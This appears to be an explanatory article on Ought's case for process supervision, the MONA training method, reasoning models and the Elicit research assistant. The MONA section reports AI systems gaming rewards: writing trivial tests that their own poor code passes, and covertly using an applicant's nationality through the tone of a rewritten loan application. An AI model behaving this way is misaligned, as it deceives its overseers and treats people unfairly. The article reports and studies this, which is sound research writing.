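In 2025 Byrnes added a note that the idea he had discussed now also went by the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind, with Rohin Shah as senior author. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinarily, training credits an action with the rewards that come later too:

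value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the last term with an overseer's opinion:

value of an action = reward now + overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer can see. It gains nothing from an early step that sets up a later trick unless the overseer approves of that step.

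In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The test cases earned a reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests and poor code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of proper tests.

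In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model didn't mention nationality, but it described the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and used the tone to decide. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

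These results add a condition to Ought's argument. In both tests, ordinary training used the same step-by-step rewards as MONA and still went wrong, because the first step also received credit for the reward on the second. To prevent gaming, developers have to judge each step and also keep later results from influencing how they train earlier ones. When Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what happened after the action, the hidden use of nationality came back.

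MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within a single step, and it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand, so the team did not recommend it for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones. It is also unclear how well the method works with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the team's third test, a small grid game, with one that had learned from examples. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained for a few thousand steps at most, where the original work used about a million, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

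### How developers came to train reasoning models

Ought's fear about end-to-end training came true for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek was unusually open about its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an early version, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct final answers and for putting the working in the right place, but did not otherwise restrict the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) noted that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies solely on outcomes.

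DeepSeek had tried process supervision early on and dropped it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists its reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and models trained to judge steps get gamed. Ought had struggled with the first two problems since 2018. The third counts against Ought's claim that process supervision leaves no measure to game. People can't judge every step at this scale, so a model has to, and its score becomes a new measure that can be gamed. In mathematics and programming, a simple check of the final answer is harder to game.

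Ought's worry about gaming looks better founded for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek used learned models of human preferences to train R1 on general requests, and found that too much of this training could lead to gaming. It therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards to its tasks having checkable answers, and cautions that such rewards may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. The tasks Ought cared about most lack checkable answers, and so far there is no good way to judge their steps either.

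Researchers have since tried rewarding both the reasoning steps and the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) adds scores for steps while keeping the check on the final answer. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of logic problems, found that training on outcomes alone made models worse at abductive reasoning, which means working back from observations to an explanation. Giving the steps a fifth of the weight in the reward fixed this.

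Outcome training can also teach some of the skills that process supervision needs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that got better at finding the first faulty step in a piece of work, though their reward depended only on their overall verdict. This resembles what Uesato's team saw in 2022. The gains were smaller for agent tasks (2.5 to 5.4 percentage points) than for mathematics, partly because agents often fail by leaving something out, and then there may be no faulty step to find.

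### Can people rely on the written reasoning?

Reasoning models write down steps that people can read, but this is only part of what Ought wanted. Its researchers had already pointed out in 2023 that a model may write reasoning it doesn't use. Their remedy was to pass the reasoning to a separate call that had no other information from which to solve the task, so that the answer had to depend on it. A reasoning model does everything in one run, without that guarantee.

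Outcome training can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate, a small example of the trade-off Ought had predicted.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured whether small models' answers depend on the reasoning they write. They cut the reasoning off at many points, made the model answer immediately, and compared its confidence in the answer with its confidence after the full reasoning. If the cut made little difference, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, both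 with and without the original question. If that model reached the same answer either way, the reasoning was complete enough to stand alone.

Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. On 19 of these, the model's answers became less dependent on its reasoning, and on 17 the reasoning became less complete. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other puzzles, the model did about as well when trained to answer without reasoning.

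This is weaker evidence about the largest models, which work on problems they probably couldn't solve without writing anything down. The study also offers some hope for Ought's approach. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that was complete and that affected the answer, both measures improved and accuracy stayed the same. But reasoning can pass their test of completeness with necessary steps missing.

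## Elicit: from forecasting tool to separate company

Ought's main attempt to apply its ideas was a product called Elicit. It began in 2020 as a web tool for judgmental forecasting, which means assigning probabilities to future events mainly by human reasoning because there is too little data for a statistical model. Ought made its case for process supervision two years later.

Someone forecasting a date entered ranges of time and gave each a probability. To give something a 50% chance of happening before 2050, for example, they left the start of the range blank, put 2050 at the end and typed 50%. The tool fitted a smooth curve to these numbers and showed what else they implied. A user who gave 30% to the years before 2035 and 50% to the years before 2050 had also given 20% to the years in between, and the curve provided a probability for any shorter period. If one of these probabilities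 looked wrong, the user changed the ranges and checked again. The ranges could overlap or even contradict each other, and their probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%.

Users could also attach notes to each range and keep every version of a forecast. Ought hoped this would help people learn from their mistakes. Once they knew the answer, they could see whether they had missed a consideration or given one too much weight.

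### Fourteen forecasts of AGI

In August 2020, an Ought employee and two others invited users of LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, to forecast when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their write-up, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, combined 14 forecasts, weighting each by its reader votes. The combined median was June 20, 2047, but the most likely date was November 2, 2033. The two are so far apart because many people expected AGI soon if existing methods were enough, and much later or never if they weren't. Individual medians ran from June 2030 to after 2100.

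Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, explained his forecast step by step. He thought existing methods would lead to AGI if developers could build a language model with human-level ability, then add vision, then get the system to act in the world. He gave these steps chances of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, each assuming that the earlier ones had worked:

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

He put a 25% chance on AGI coming from existing methods, most likely around 2029. He spread another 60% evenly over the years to 2100, in case AGI needed breakthroughs, and left 15% for later or never.

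Calculated by hand, Perez's numbers give a median near the end of 2053. Existing methods contribute 25 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median, and the other 25 come from the first 33 of the 79 years over which he spread his 60%. But his curve in the tool had a median of 2046. He later noticed that the smoothing had made the curve slope down toward 2100 when he meant it to stay flat, which probably explains most of the difference.

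Perez also wanted to blend his forecast with one by a user called datscilly, who had started from the rule of thumb that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research began in 1956, so it was 64 years old, and the rule gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2084. Datscilly then moved the forecast earlier because existing methods might be enough to reach AGI. Another user objected to counting calendar years instead of years of work by researchers. Most of that work was recent, so counting it would suggest much earlier dates.

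One of the organizers computed the blend, putting 25% on Perez's scenario for existing methods, 60% on datscilly's forecast for the years before 2100, and 15% on later or never. The median moved from 2046 to 2040. Perez thought the result represented his beliefs better but worried about double counting, since datscilly's forecast arguably already included the chance that existing methods would work.

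Putting numbers on assumptions also made them easier to challenge. Ben Pace, one of the thread's organizers, had put a 30% probability on humanity preventing anyone from building AGI until it has made the technology safe. Another user called this wildly optimistic, and Pace lowered the figure to 15%, which now also included the collapse of civilization.

In another exchange, a user compared two forecasts of the chance of AGI before 2030, Daniel Kokotajlo's 39% and Sammy Martin's 5%. The user proposed a bet at the midpoint of 22%, in which Martin would pay $78 if AGI came by then and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. Each would gain an average of $17 by his own forecast. Martin accepted, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would probably be dead or have little need of the money.

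### What were they forecasting?

Several readers complained that the thread never defined AGI. The organizers wrote that the vague question had worked surprisingly well. People used the definition they preferred, which showed where they disagreed about the question itself. Tim Dettmers, a researcher on efficient deep learning, counted a system as AGI only if it made no "silly" mistakes, and his forecast looked very different from the others. Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI instead.

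This is a good defense of the thread as a conversation, but not of its combined median, which averages answers to different questions. The organizers acknowledged this and said they gave the figures mostly out of curiosity. A commenter on the write-up went further and said the numbers weren't meaningful, because AGI could mean anything from a collection of systems that replace most menial jobs to a single system that does everything a person can.

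That year, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, was building a model of when transformative AI might arrive. Ought also connected the tool to this model so that readers could see other people's forecasts for its inputs, as Cotra (2020) explained in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

### Forecasting as a proving ground

Ought wanted machines to do much more of this work. It called automated forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally". The tool would first learn by imitating the reasoning users entered, then suggest factors and subquestions. Eventually it would suggest a complete decomposition, so that users could check the parts even when they couldn't check the whole.

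AI forecasters have since nearly caught up with professionals on questions that resolve within months. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, compares a team of its best professionals with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
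| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', while −0.26 means it was about 0.3% lower. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. But professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually.

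The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a different benchmark, also announced near-equality in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). Neither result is much evidence about the 30-year forecasts that Ought cared about.

### Did decomposition get them there?

Better models explain much of the progress, but Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament also found that the programs people build around models had begun to matter more. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run a search and then use one standard prompt. The best of these came second out of 96 in mid-2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, despite using a newer model. According to its maker, the winning bot ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined repeated forecasts, so it divided up the work, though it did not necessarily break the question into smaller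 ones.

Metaculus surveyed bot makers and asked whether their bots researched subquestions. Bots that did tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.24 across 41 bots), but that could easily be chance. Using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was more strongly associated with success, at 0.42, but this wasn't significant either after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether subquestions improve AI forecasts. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast their answers. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the original question, with or without this material. Subquestions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability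 and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the resamples, so the gain is probably real. It is less clear that decomposition caused it, because the subquestions also brought in more research, most of it two days newer. The study did not test a forecaster that did the same amount of extra research without splitting the question.

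Models may also fail to find the right subquestions. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues asked models to predict which factual questions would divide their own forecasts, then generated many forecasts of the same event and compared them in pairs to find where they actually disagreed. For a basketball game, one predicted question was whether free throws would be decisive, but the actual forecasts differed on how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game.

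The predicted and actual lists overlapped less than they did after the team pooled them and relabeled the items at random. This baseline is demanding because two lists drawn from the same pool would score about the same as the shuffled ones. The result therefore shows that the lists differ systematically, not that the models are worse than guessing. The points on which forecasts disagree also aren't always the ones that matter most in the world. But Reber and colleagues cite another benchmark, CruxBench, which measures how far the answer to the question a model chooses moves a prediction market, and the best model barely beat a random baseline. Ought had hoped that language models would suggest "the complete list of factors" for a user to accept or reject, but on this evidence the user would still need to ask what was missing.

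### From forecasts to research papers

Ought soon moved away from forecasting. It had also built Ergo, a code library for combining people's forecasts with models, and it later said this work had shown that forecasters often needed better research and reasoning more than they needed software for handling probabilities. In December 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, a LessWrong post by Byun under the username jungofthewon, invited users to try new features in Elicit. Elicit could now use OpenAI's GPT-3 to find think-tank publications and datasets, or to break a vague query into subquestions. Users could also create their own actions by giving a few examples, without programming.

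During 2021 these features grew into a different product, also called Elicit, a research assistant that found academic papers, summarized them and answered questions about them. Ought built it from separate language-model tasks, in line with the approach it would soon call process supervision. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system might break the question into smaller ones, such as whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo, and return the relevant passage for a person to check.

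In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, Ought presented the assistant as alignment work. It wanted to make good reasoning easier and to show that a useful system could be built from steps people understand. Later that year, it said it also hoped other developers would copy the approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety. A product also let the staff learn from people with real problems, which experiments with film reviews had not done.

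A reader asked whether Elicit might speed up AI development more than safety research, or help companies and armies that cared little about side effects. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to speed up AI noticeably, it should be just as useful to safety researchers. Ought expected better thinking about risks, and a shift toward safer ways of building AI, to outweigh any harm. It wanted careless users to have the tool too, because they might then notice more of the consequences of their actions.

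The first part of this reply is weak, because a tool that helps everyone equally will still mostly speed up AI development if more people work on that than on safety. Ought planned to focus on safety researchers, but admitted it was "not doing this very well today". The reader also remained uneasy because important decision-makers often neglect serious risks they could predict quite well, such as pandemics.

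The same reader asked whether Ought should worry less about commercial success. Ought answered that, as a nonprofit, it had no obligation to make a profitable product and would pursue one only as far as doing so served its mission. In August 2022 it was experimenting with user donations and said it might later launch more commercial spin-offs.

### The 2023 spin-out

Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company, a public benefit corporation (a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose besides profit). Stuhlmüller became Elicit's chief executive.

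Three members of Ought's board decided on the sale: Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher. Ought said that none had a conflict of interest in the new company, and that they took advice from nonprofit lawyers and got an independent valuation of the property. The valuation mattered because a US charity may not sell its assets to the people who run it for less than they are worth, and Ought's founder was on the buying side. He had also been its sole member, with the power to choose its directors. If he still held that power during the sale, the board was less independent of him than it appears.

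Ought kept a stake in the company, and the board argued that its value made the sale financially prudent for the nonprofit. Ought didn't announce the size of the stake or the sale price, so outsiders can't judge that claim. The board's other reason for the sale was that a company could raise the money to expand.

The company had already raised $9 million. According to Elicit, the venture fund Fifty Years led the round, and individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. The company said it kept Ought's mission of using machine learning to scale up good reasoning, "starting with researchers". It also launched a version of Elicit that could collect findings across many papers, such as all the known effects of creatine.

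### The company since then

In February 2025 the company raised another $22 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Spark Capital and Footwork. Elicit reported more than 400,000 monthly users at the time, up from 200,000 at the spin-out and about 1,500 in early 2022.

Later user figures are less reliable. The job-listings site Simplify reports that Elicit now claims 5 million users, while another business profile gives just over 2 million. Neither figure is clearly a monthly count, and Simplify dates the 400,000 figure to 2023, when the company was reporting half that. By the end of August 2026, Elicit was selling plans for individual professionals, teams and large organizations.

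Accuracy matters most in systematic reviews, which aim to find every relevant study on a question. A user can correct a wrong summary by opening the paper, but that doesn't reveal papers the search missed. In 2022 a user who tried Elicit on familiar subjects found that it missed several studies they expected. Ought was then checking Elicit's answers with contractors and user feedback, and said it would probably run a more formal evaluation, such as a randomized trial, at some point. In 2026 the jobs site Simplify still lists missed studies in tests on systematic reviews among the company's weaknesses, but its brief remark is weak evidence of how often this happens.

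Ought has shown little sign of resuming work, and in January 2026 the spin-out was still the newest entry on its *Updates* page. At the time of the sale, the nonprofit's board said Ought might resume activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. At Elicit's 2025 valuation, each percent of the company that Ought still owned would be worth about $1 million, but Ought could spend that money only after selling shares or receiving a payout.
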